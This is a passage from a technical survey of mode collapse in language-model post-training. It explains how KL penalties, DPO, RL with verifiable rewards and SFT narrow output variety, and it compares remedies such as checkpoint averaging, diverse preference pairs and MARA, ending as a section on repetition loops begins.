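where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer answer $y$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of 55 to 45 are raised to the tenth power:

| Penalty strength β | Odds of the first answer | Split | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55 to 45 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88 to 12 | 1.26 |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98 to 2 | 1.04 |
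| 0.01 | About 520 million to 1 | Nearly 100 to 0 | 1.00 |

Slocum and colleagues say that $\beta$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other, the optimal model with a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

Small preferences also add up over a long answer, even though raters might hardly care about any one choice. Suppose a story contains ten independent choices, each between two options that are equally likely under the reference model, and raters prefer one option to the other 55% of the time. The reference model writes each version of the story about 0.1% of the time. At the optimum with a $\beta$ of 0.1, the version with all ten preferred options appears 28% of the time, and with a $\beta$ of 0.05 it appears 84% of the time.

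Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. In many of the stories, the doctor had the same name and the same relationship to the patient.

They blame the KL penalty, because a single number controls two different things. The penalty can be split into

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

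The first term, the cross-entropy, is low when the model writes what the reference model would probably write. The second is the entropy, or spread, of the model's own answers. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the model move away from the reference therefore also weakens the incentive to keep its answers varied. Removing the penalty entirely would make things worse. The optimal model would then put all its probability on the answer with the higher reward, even if only 51% of raters preferred it.

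Some concentration is desirable. If one answer is correct and 45% of raters chose the wrong one by mistake, a model should not give the wrong answer 45% of the time. Raters disagree on about 37% of the comparisons in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and researchers think much of that disagreement is noise. The formula treats differences in taste and careless ratings the same way.

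Real training need not reach the optimum. RLHF runs usually stop early, and DPO data often contains only one verdict for each pair of answers, rather than a split such as 55 to 45. DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling as the model favours the chosen answer more strongly, without ever reaching a minimum. The squeezing effect described earlier can then narrow the model's output further. Results also vary by task. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study led by Kirk in which RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction-following.

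### Equal rewards keep rare answers rare

Verifiable rewards avoid exaggerating raters' tastes, because every correct answer earns the same score. They still do not encourage a model to use several solutions. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare any two answers at the optimum:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \times e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

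When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the odds stay the same as the reference model's for any value of $\beta$. For example, suppose the reference model solves a problem with algebra 30% of the time, solves it with a diagram 2% of the time, and gets it wrong 68% of the time. With a very weak penalty, the optimal model gives almost no wrong answers, and uses algebra about 94% of the time and a diagram about 6% of the time. The diagram is more common than before, but the odds are still 15 to 1 against it.

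In this example, variety falls only because the wrong answers are gone; the correct answers are exactly as varied as before. The theory therefore implies that equal rewards cannot create variety among good answers where the base model had little, but not that they destroy existing variety among them.

Unequal rewards can change the odds, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the change larger. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the diagram becomes as likely as algebra when its reward is 0.27 higher. If $\beta$ is 0.001, a difference of 0.0027 is enough. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that, with this weaker penalty, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two initially equal answers more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A learned reward model rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score, so with a weak penalty, a meaningless difference in scores can lead the model to give one of them almost every time.

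A KL penalty in either direction can lead to varied or concentrated output, depending mainly on its strength, the reward gaps and the reference model's probabilities. Some researchers have hoped to preserve variety by penalising KL(reference‖policy) instead of the usual KL(policy‖reference). GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the shape of the optimum but preserves the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers.

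The equal-reward result may also help explain why wording stays varied. If a reward depends on an answer's main idea, two phrasings of that idea score the same, so maximising the reward doesn't require choosing between them. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with GRPO and a learned reward model, phrase variety rose from 0.413 to 0.497, while embedding distance fell slightly, from 0.220 to 0.193.

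### Why training can end with a single answer

In another experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers in all but one of the ordinary RL runs. In most of those runs it gave 1, which the base model already preferred.

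The optimum cannot fully explain this result. It would keep the base model's odds of producing 1 rather than 2, and therefore its preference for 1, but a few runs settled on 2. The training process must have narrowed the output further.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one way this can happen. They study a simplified model that chooses directly among a few outcomes, each with its own logit. Without a KL penalty, and with exact gradients in place of samples, the odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

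$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

where $A$ is the advantage, the outcome's reward minus the current average. Each outcome's push is multiplied by its own probability because the model samples likely outcomes more often.

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.6. The average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. Each answer's push is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.18 for the first and 0.06 for the second. The 3 to 1 odds between them therefore start to grow at 12% per unit of training time, although the two answers are equally good. As the first answer becomes more common, its share of the push increases further.

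Collapse is not inevitable in practical training with equal rewards, although Sinha, Elango and Liu conclude that it is whenever a model maximises the average reward. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and both advantages shrink towards zero, so the drift slows. If every answer already earns the same reward, the exact gradient is zero and the odds do not move. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back towards those of the reference model. The 1-or-2 runs had this penalty, so sampling noise probably contributed to their collapse. When a small group happens to contain only 1s, training can reinforce only 1, which makes the next group more likely to contain only 1s too.

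The same paper tested GRPO on a small grid with four equally rewarded regions. Even with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, the model ended up visiting mostly one region. Many recent recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty, which would hold the odds near those of the base model.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Human preferences can also favour the answers that a base model was already likely to give. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and link it to findings in psychology that people like text they find familiar and easy to process. They tested for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable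 under a base model.

To see what this does to training, suppose the reward $r$ consists of an answer's true quality $q$ plus a bonus for familiarity with weight $\alpha$:

$$r = q + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Substituting this into the KL-regularised optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{q/\beta}$$

If three jokes are equally good and have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, training on an unbiased reward leaves those probabilities unchanged. With the biased reward and $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$, the exponent is 2, so the probabilities are squared and rescaled to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A weaker KL penalty makes the exponent larger and the leading joke more dominant. Because the bias breaks ties between equally good answers, it matters most in tasks that have many of them, such as creative writing.

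Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. These values come from average log-probabilities per token, so we cannot put them directly into a formula for whole answers. They do show that the bias exists in this dataset and favours narrower output.

Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity or organisation. If clear text is more probable under a base model, part of the apparent bias is a preference for better writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that quality falls at both ends of the probability range, and that text sampled to be improbable is often defective.

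Replacing human raters with AI judges does not obviously help. The same paper describes earlier work in which judges that seemed to favour their own writing turned out to favour any text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model, as a judge, favours predictable writing.

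### How SFT narrows a model

SFT has no reward to maximise, and its loss favours a model that is as varied as its training data. But errors from limited data can increase or decrease that variety. Skobelev and colleagues show this by splitting the expected change in collision probability into three parts.

The first part is random error, which always increases collisions. Suppose half of a population answers "yes" to a question, and two training runs produce models that say "yes" 60% and 40% of the time. The average is correct, but two answers from either model match 52% of the time, compared with 50% in the population. The second part, the square of any consistent error, also increases collisions. The third part depends on which answers the consistent error affects, and it can outweigh the other two. If the model still gives too much probability to answers that the population rarely gives,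 it may end up more varied than the population.

The source of the examples can matter more than these errors. If a developer takes every answer from one teacher model, SFT trains the student to copy that teacher's habits, so the student's output can be narrow even when the training fully succeeds. The overview *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that text from ChatGPT has spread across the web and into other developers' datasets. A model can therefore pick up the narrowness of ChatGPT's writing without any preference training of its own.

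### Olmo 3 stage by stage

The Allen Institute published versions of its Olmo 3 models from each stage of training, so Karouzos and colleagues could see at which stage variety disappeared. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarisation, maths, programming and story writing. Each version wrote 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6.

The models belong to three lines:

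- Think, the reasoning line, had SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RL with verifiable rewards followed.
- Instruct, which answers without writing out its reasoning, had SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, then DPO and the same kind of RL.
- RL-Zero models had only RL, applied directly to the base model with a different reward in each version.

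The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance:

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

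The largest loss of variety came from SFT, which does not fit the view that preference training is mainly responsible. However, SFT also increased variety in the Instruct model. Its developers started from the Think model after its SFT stage, when it had 38% of the base model's variety left. SFT on the broader data raised this to 62%. The −38 in the table compares Instruct after SFT with the base model, so it does not show the 24 points that the Instruct SFT stage added.

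DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mostly to the starting point, since Think had little variety left to lose. But Instruct also lost a larger share of the variety it had before DPO, about 37% compared with about 11% for Think. The two model lines used different preference pairs, and no run swapped them, so the data may explain part of the gap.

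On average, RL slightly increased variety in Think and slightly reduced it in Instruct, although neither line had a KL penalty at this stage. The effect differed greatly between tasks. On GSM8K, a single stage of RL on Instruct removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues think the reward concentrated probability on the most common correct method, as we would expect from the theory of equal rewards and sampling.

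Other studies attribute the loss of variety to different stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training in that study, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all the answers to a question meant the same thing. In the Think line, variety on the same test was 79% below the base model's, and most of the line's losses came from SFT. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier papers that attribute collapse in storytelling to DPO, collapse in creative tasks to the reward stage and collapse in reasoning to SFT. These results are compatible if the loss depends on the data at each stage and on how much variety the previous stage left.

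The Olmo comparison supports that account but doesn't prove it, because Think and Instruct differ in the format and subject matter of their examples as well as in the number of teachers. A cleaner experiment would run SFT from the same base model on the same prompts and change only how many models wrote the answers.

### How much of the lost variety was worth keeping

The 93% for RL-Zero is weaker evidence that RL preserves variety than it looks, because the RL-Zero models had improved very little, and a model that hardly changes will keep most of its variety whatever the training method. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, and Think's and Instruct's more than 97% of the time. Most of the 15 tasks were also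 outside the area that any one reward covered.

The type of reward made some difference. RL-Zero kept 99% of the base model's variety when rewarded for following instructions and 88% when rewarded for working code. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a more specific reward leaves fewer acceptable answers.

A fall in variety can also be an improvement. If a base model gives eight correct solutions and eight different wrong ones, removing the wrong ones makes its output less varied and more useful. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers recalculated variety using only the correct answers, to see how much of the loss remained:

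| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three tests) | 57% to 64% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

More than 90% of the apparent collapse on HumanEval therefore came from wrong programs disappearing. On IFEval, most of it was a real loss of variety among correct answers. This calculation can't be done for stories or questions of opinion, because they have no answer key.

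The researchers removed Think's written reasoning and scored only its final answers. The model may still reach those answers by different routes. To test whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing, they made the Think models answer directly. Variety stayed about the same, while accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval. The narrowing is therefore in the trained weights, and a user cannot undo it by turning reasoning off.

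Low variety also reduces the benefit of asking a model several times. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised GSM8K accuracy by 24 points for the base model but by only 0.4 points for Think. Think was already far more accurate and gave nearly the same answer each time. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%). On TruthfulQA, the majority answer was less accurate than a single answer for every model, because the samples tended to agree on a misconception.

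## What reverses mode collapse

Some remedies restore variety that a model has lost, while others only prevent further loss in the next stage of training. Because lowering the quality of a model's answers is the easiest way to make them more varied, both kinds of remedy need a quality check.

### SFT on a sample of the wanted variety

SFT can narrow a model when the examples are few or come from a single teacher, but many examples from a varied source can widen it again. Skobelev and colleagues prove a limit on how far a model's variety can differ from that of its target population:

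$$\left|C(\text{target}) - C(\text{model})\right| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{model})}$$

Here $C$ is the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. The proof treats two independent answers as a pair, which doubles the divergence between the two distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, including a match, can differ between the distributions by at most the square root of half the divergence for pairs.

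The divergence in this formula is the part of the SFT loss that training can reduce, so a model whose loss is close enough to the minimum must give answers with roughly the right variety. Suppose two people in a group give the same answer to a question 40% of the time. If the divergence is 0.01, two answers from the model match between 30% and 50% of the time. If it is 0.0001, they match between 39% and 41% of the time.

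The bound applies to the loss over the whole population, so a low loss on a small training set does not limit the collision probability. The bound is also of little use for long answers, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 3 over 300 tokens, and at 3 the bound allows any collision probability.

Skobelev and colleagues tested the idea on four small instruction-tuned models and three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question with lettered options. The table shows how often two of a model's answers matched, relative to how often two people from the same group gave matching answers. Each entry gives the range of medians across the three surveys.

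| Model | Before SFT | Highest ratio at any dataset size | With all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 1.92–1.95 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 2.19–2.72 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.18–1.97 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99–1.10 | 1.34–2.22 | 0.99–1.02 |

The full datasets contained between 1.5 and 4.7 million answers, but about 3,000 were enough to bring every model within 10% of the human level when training stopped early. Smaller samples could make a model worse. On one survey, a small dataset cut Qwen3.5-2B's effective number of answers by more than half, although the model had started close to the human level.

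A model can have the right amount of variety and still give the wrong answers. If 70% of a group says "yes", a model that says "no" 70% of the time has the same collision probability as the group. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured how much probability would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the human one. The median fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The variety also stayed close to the human level when they compared the models with respondents left out of training. But the questions were the same in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show that the variety carries over to new questions.

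A second experiment used accepted Python solutions to programming problems. Complete programs almost never match exactly, so the researchers compared their structure by counting the edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into another's. A ratio above 1 means that the model's programs resemble each other more than people's do:

| Model | Similarity ratio before → after SFT | Share of outputs that were valid Python |
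|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 → 0.97 | 94.8% → 91.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 → 0.97 | 99.0% → 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 → 1.00 | 13.5% → 89.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 → 0.92 | 43.1% → 67.4% |

SFT brought both model families closer to the human level, lowering the ratio for the Gemma models and raising it for the Qwen models. The evidence for Qwen is weaker because the ratio covers only valid programs, and the Qwen models produced few of those before training. Qwen3.5-4B was set by default to write out its reasoning first, and it had only 1,024 tokens for the whole output. The Gemma models' programs became more varied, but more of them failed to parse. The similarity score also doesn't measure whether a program solves the problem.

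This remedy requires many people's answers to the same prompts, as a sample of the variety the developer wants. Surveys and programming contests provide large numbers of such answers, but most chatbot requests do not.

### Averaging early and late checkpoints

If SFT has gone on too long, a developer may be able to recover the lost variety from an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on maths solutions for ten passes. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@32 peaked early and then fell. They then averaged each weight in a late checkpoint with the same weight after the first pass. With a suitable mix, the averaged model beat the last checkpoint on pass@1 and the early one on pass@k.

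After long SFT, the model nearly always solved some test problems and nearly always failed the others, so extra attempts added little. Averaging raised the mean success rate and made success rates more even across problems. Sampling at a higher temperature also made them more even, but lowered the mean.

The averaged Gemma model also did 5% to 7% better on a harder maths test when a majority vote or a reward model chose among its answers. RL that started from averaged weights reached a higher pass@1 with less data than RL from either the last checkpoint or an early one. Dang and colleagues give a reason why the starting point matters. In a simplified model with several equally good answers, they prove that GRPO without a KL penalty eventually produces only one of them, while basic policy-gradient training with the penalty ends with the same relative odds among the good answers as at the start.

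Averaging takes almost no compute if the developer has kept an early checkpoint. Most of the evidence comes from models with 2 billion parameters or fewer, though the method also worked on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions.

### Choosing different preference pairs

Diverse preference optimisation keeps the DPO loss and changes only which answers form a pair. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to each prompt from the model and score them with a reward model. They then take the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the preferred answer and the most typical of the low-scoring ones as the rejected answer.

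Suppose a model writes three good stories, two about a lighthouse keeper (scored 9.0 and 8.9) and one about a beekeeper (8.7). It also writes three poor ones, two about a lighthouse keeper (3.4 and 3.2) and one about a dragon (3.0). Ordinary DPO would typically pair the best story with the worst, which trains the model to prefer a lighthouse keeper to a dragon. Diverse preference optimisation would instead train it to prefer the beekeeper story, which is unusual among the good ones, to one of the poor lighthouse stories. Developers can count a story as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains rare words, or if a judge model picks it out.

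The analysis of squeezing described earlier suggests why this might work, since pushing down a common answer spreads its probability over the alternatives.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked to invent a random person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. It chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The new method raised the share of distinct names, places and jobs by up to 30% over this starting model. Compared with online DPO, which had reduced variety further, the gain was up to 46%, with better quality. For story writing, Lanchantin and colleagues report a 74.6% increase in variety, with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

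The method still needs a reliable way to judge quality. In the random-person test every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so the main pairs taught the model only to prefer rare answers to common ones. The researchers added pairs of valid and invalid answers to keep quality from falling.

### Splitting the KL penalty

The usual KL penalty puts an entropy term and a cross-entropy term under one weight, as described earlier. Slocum and colleagues give each term its own weight, in a method called soft preference learning:

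$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A developer can therefore raise $\alpha$ to encourage variety without changing $\beta$, the penalty on text unlike the reference model's. Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ gives the standard objective. In the DPO version, $\alpha$ multiplies the log-probabilities of the model being trained and $\beta$ multiplies the reference model's.

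For two answers, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer answer $y$. Take the earlier example of a 55 to 45 preference between two answers that the reference model finds equally likely. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, the optimal model splits 88 to 12. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 gives 73 to 27, and raising it to 1 gives 55 to 45, the same split as the raters.

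Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a public preference dataset and compared their method with DPO at various sampling temperatures. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three variety measures. In all nine pairs, their method gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than raising DPO's temperature. In six, it also beat sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens.

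Quality still fell as variety rose. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium maths problems. On the hardest school maths problems, soft preference learning was 10% ahead of DPO when each model had 128 attempts, and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Reproducing the raters' split exactly did not work best in practice, perhaps because some disagreement between raters is error that a model should not copy.

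### Changing the reward in RL

With equal rewards, the optimum of KL-regularised RL preserves the reference model's odds between correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the reward of rare good answers by just enough to cancel those odds. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks the good answer $z$ that is most probable under the reference model and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

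$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Answers below a quality threshold keep their original reward. In the earlier problem with an algebra solution and a rarer diagram solution, the formula gives the diagram a bonus of 0.27 when $\beta$ is 0.1, which makes the two solutions equally likely.

In the task where the model had to output 1 or 2, many of the runs with MARA ended close to an even split, while ordinary runs nearly always collapsed. For open-ended requests, GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to RLOO, a relative of GRPO, and set the quality threshold from the scores in each batch:

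| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Score from a separate reward model | Phrase variety | Embedding distance | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA with KL(policy‖reference) | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA with KL(reference‖policy) | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA improved quality and phrase variety, but embedding distance stayed below the starting model's. The count of distinct kinds of answer has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the last row suggests a gain. MARA may add little variety of ideas because it evens out the probabilities of individual texts, which gives an idea with a thousand phrasings a hundred times the total probability of an idea with ten. The formula would also reward a correct answer with odd padding, unless the quality score penalises it.

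Inverse-probability scaling, as used by Sinha, Elango and Liu, divides each answer's reward by how often its outcome, rather than its text, appears in the group. Suppose a group of eight contains five answers that reach correct solution A, one that reaches correct solution B, and two wrong answers. Each A answer earns 1 ÷ (5/8), or 1.6, and the B answer earns 1 ÷ (1/8), or 8. The total reward for each solution is then 8, so the common one is no longer reinforced more just because it is common. GRPO then computes its advantages from these rewards as usual.

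They tested this on problems that have a known, finite set of valid solutions, and measured the share of those solutions that the trained model found:

| Task | GRPO | With inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit the observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains from any RL remedy in this section, but the tasks suit the method, which relies on counting repeated outcomes. If all eight answers in a group are different essays, every frequency is 1/8, every reward grows by the same factor, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change. Frequencies from small groups are also noisy. On the first task, with groups of four, the model found 17.6% of the solutions, and results for larger groups varied unevenly with the settings.

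Another drawback is that, in theory, a model trained with graded rewards keeps giving worse answers some of the time. The method is meant to make each answer's probability proportional to its reward, so three possible answers with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5 would have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%.

### Changing the divergence in RL

Other researchers change the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual KL(policy‖reference) penalty lets a model abandon solutions it used to find, and that KL(reference‖policy) would penalise it for doing so. Before training, their method samples eight answers to each problem and identifies the problems the model already solves nearly every time. During RL, the penalty applies only to those problems, using saved answers from the starting model, so the model is free to explore on the rest. Another version uses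 the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares the policy and the reference with their average.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, then tested it on the same benchmark family (Bird) and on a different one (Spider). The pass@1 columns show accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token:

| Penalty | Bird pass@1 | Bird pass@16 | Spider pass@1 | Spider pass@16 |
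|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| KL(policy‖reference) | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| KL(reference‖policy) on mastered problems | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| JS on mastered problems | 61.4 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 87.2 |
| JS on all problems | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

The new penalties recovered part of the lost pass@16, especially on Spider. Applying the JS penalty to every problem preserved the most pass@16, but first-attempt accuracy then fell below GRPO's on both benchmarks.

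These results seem to conflict with those of GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that reversing the direction of the KL penalty did not prevent collapse by itself. But Li, Zhou and colleagues also had the model rehearse what it could already do, because penalising KL(reference‖policy) on saved answers amounts to running SFT on them. The benefit may come from this replay as much as from the choice of divergence. *SAGE* (2026) reviews similar attempts and warns that weakening the pull towards the reference model can raise pass@k but often makes training unstable, leading to reward hacking or a lower pass@1.

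### What temperature and prompting can do

A user who cannot retrain the model can still increase variety by raising the sampling temperature. A temperature of $T$ raises the odds between two tokens to the power $1/T$, so a higher temperature brings the odds closer to even. Turning off written reasoning did not restore variety in the Olmo 3 Think models, and it made them less accurate.

A modest increase in temperature is often too weak to fix a badly collapsed choice. In the earlier example, an 80 to 20 preference became odds of about a million to one when $\beta$ was 0.1. A temperature of 1.4 reduces those odds only to about 20,000 to 1, and restoring the original 4 to 1 would take a temperature of 10. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can use a temperature that high by sampling only from the listed options.

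In ordinary text, raising the temperature also affects every token where only one choice makes sense. Suppose each token in a 100-token answer has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense at a temperature of 1. About 10% of answers then contain at least one nonsensical token. At 1.4, the chance per token rises to about 0.7%, and the share of answers with at least one rises to 51%. In Slocum and colleagues' examples, DPO at a temperature of 1.4 produced more varied stories but also strings of non-words. Lanchantin and colleagues saw quality drop sharply when they raised the temperature in the random-person task. Modest increases can still help on hard problems when the user can check many attempts.

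Better ways of choosing answers might recover more. Dang and colleagues estimate that Gemma's best pass@2 on school maths problems would rise from 57% to 76% if it submitted its two most probable distinct answers instead of two random samples. The correct answer was often still among the model's likely answers, but ordinary sampling kept repeating the most probable one. The estimate assumes an ideal method, since finding the two most probable answers normally takes many samples.

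Prompting has similar limits. The survey prompts described each respondent's age, sex, education and region, and three of the four models still gave matching answers far too often before SFT. The prompt that produced so many people called Astrid asked for a random person. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers in one reply, with a probability for each. The model can then list alternatives that it would rarely give as its only answer, but only ones it learned in training.

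### Which remedy fits which cause

The experiments use different models, tasks and measures of variety, so the sizes of their gains do not rank the remedies. Their mechanisms are a better guide:

| Cause of the collapse | Remedy to try first | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow or scarce SFT examples | SFT on answers from many sources | A large sample of the wanted variety |
| Too many passes of SFT | Averaging with an early checkpoint | A saved checkpoint |
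| Preference pairs that favour typical answers | Diverse preference optimisation | A quality score and a measure of difference |
| An objective that exaggerates small preferences | A separate weight for entropy | Another preference-training run |
| RL that reinforces the commonest correct outcome | Inverse-probability scaling | Outcomes that a program can count |
| RL that leaves rare correct texts rare | MARA | Reference probabilities and a quality threshold |
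| RL that loses solutions to mastered problems | Rehearsal on saved correct answers | Samples from before RL |

A developer planning several stages should address SFT first, because ordinary RL that rewards all correct answers equally does not make rare ones more likely relative to common ones. In the Olmo 3 Think line, most of the variety disappeared during SFT, so changing only the later RL reward would not have prevented most of the loss. When a task has one right answer and allows one attempt, variety has little value in itself, so the developer should choose a method by its effect on first-try accuracy. In these experiments, averaging checkpoints and penalising drift only on mastered problems improved that accuracy. Raising the temperature lowered it, and applying the JS penalty to every problem left it below ordinary GRPO's.

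## Repetition loops

A repetition loop happens within a single answer and keeps it from reaching a conclusion, whereas mode collapse becomes visible when we compare several answers. We can therefore use loops to test, as promised earlier, whether only RL can fix how a model generates.

### Why a loop sustains itself

Each repetition makes the next one more likely. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) measured this effect in eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by putting up to 200 copies of a sentence in the prefix and recording the probability of each token in the next copy. The odds in favour of continuing rose steeply over the first few copies. After 200 copies, the median odds ranged from about 400 to 1 to about 65 million to 1, depending on the model. Researchers usually attribute the effect to induction heads, parts of the network that match the current text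 to an earlier occurrence and raise the probability of whatever came next there.

To complete another copy, the model has to choose the loop's token at every position, so the chance of another copy is a product of token probabilities. The table shows this for a ten-token sentence, assuming that each token has one alternative and that the probabilities stay fixed:

| Probability of each loop token | Chance of another copy | Average further copies | Average further copies at temperature 0.5 |
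|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 9 | 980 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 99 | About 100,000 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds at every position, which turns a short repetition into a long loop. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the model always picks the most likely token, so it cannot leave a loop once the loop's next token is always the most likely one.

Top-p sampling can have the same effect. It keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.9, so a loop token with a probability of 0.9 becomes the only candidate. In the last ten repetitions that Chen and Wang measured, every test passage had an exit without this setting, but 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model, had none with it.

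Users can also penalise repeated text during sampling, but some repetition is legitimate. Chen and Wang found that DRY, a popular penalty on repeated phrases, lowered accuracy on maths tests by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations reuse the same expressions.

A small change at the start of a loop can prevent it. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found loops in 26.6% of a Llama model's greedy outputs. They replaced the first two tokens of each loop with likely alternatives and let the model continue, which cut the rate to 10.8%. With random sampling, the rate fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, though some of that drop may come from sampling again.

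### How reasoning models enter loops

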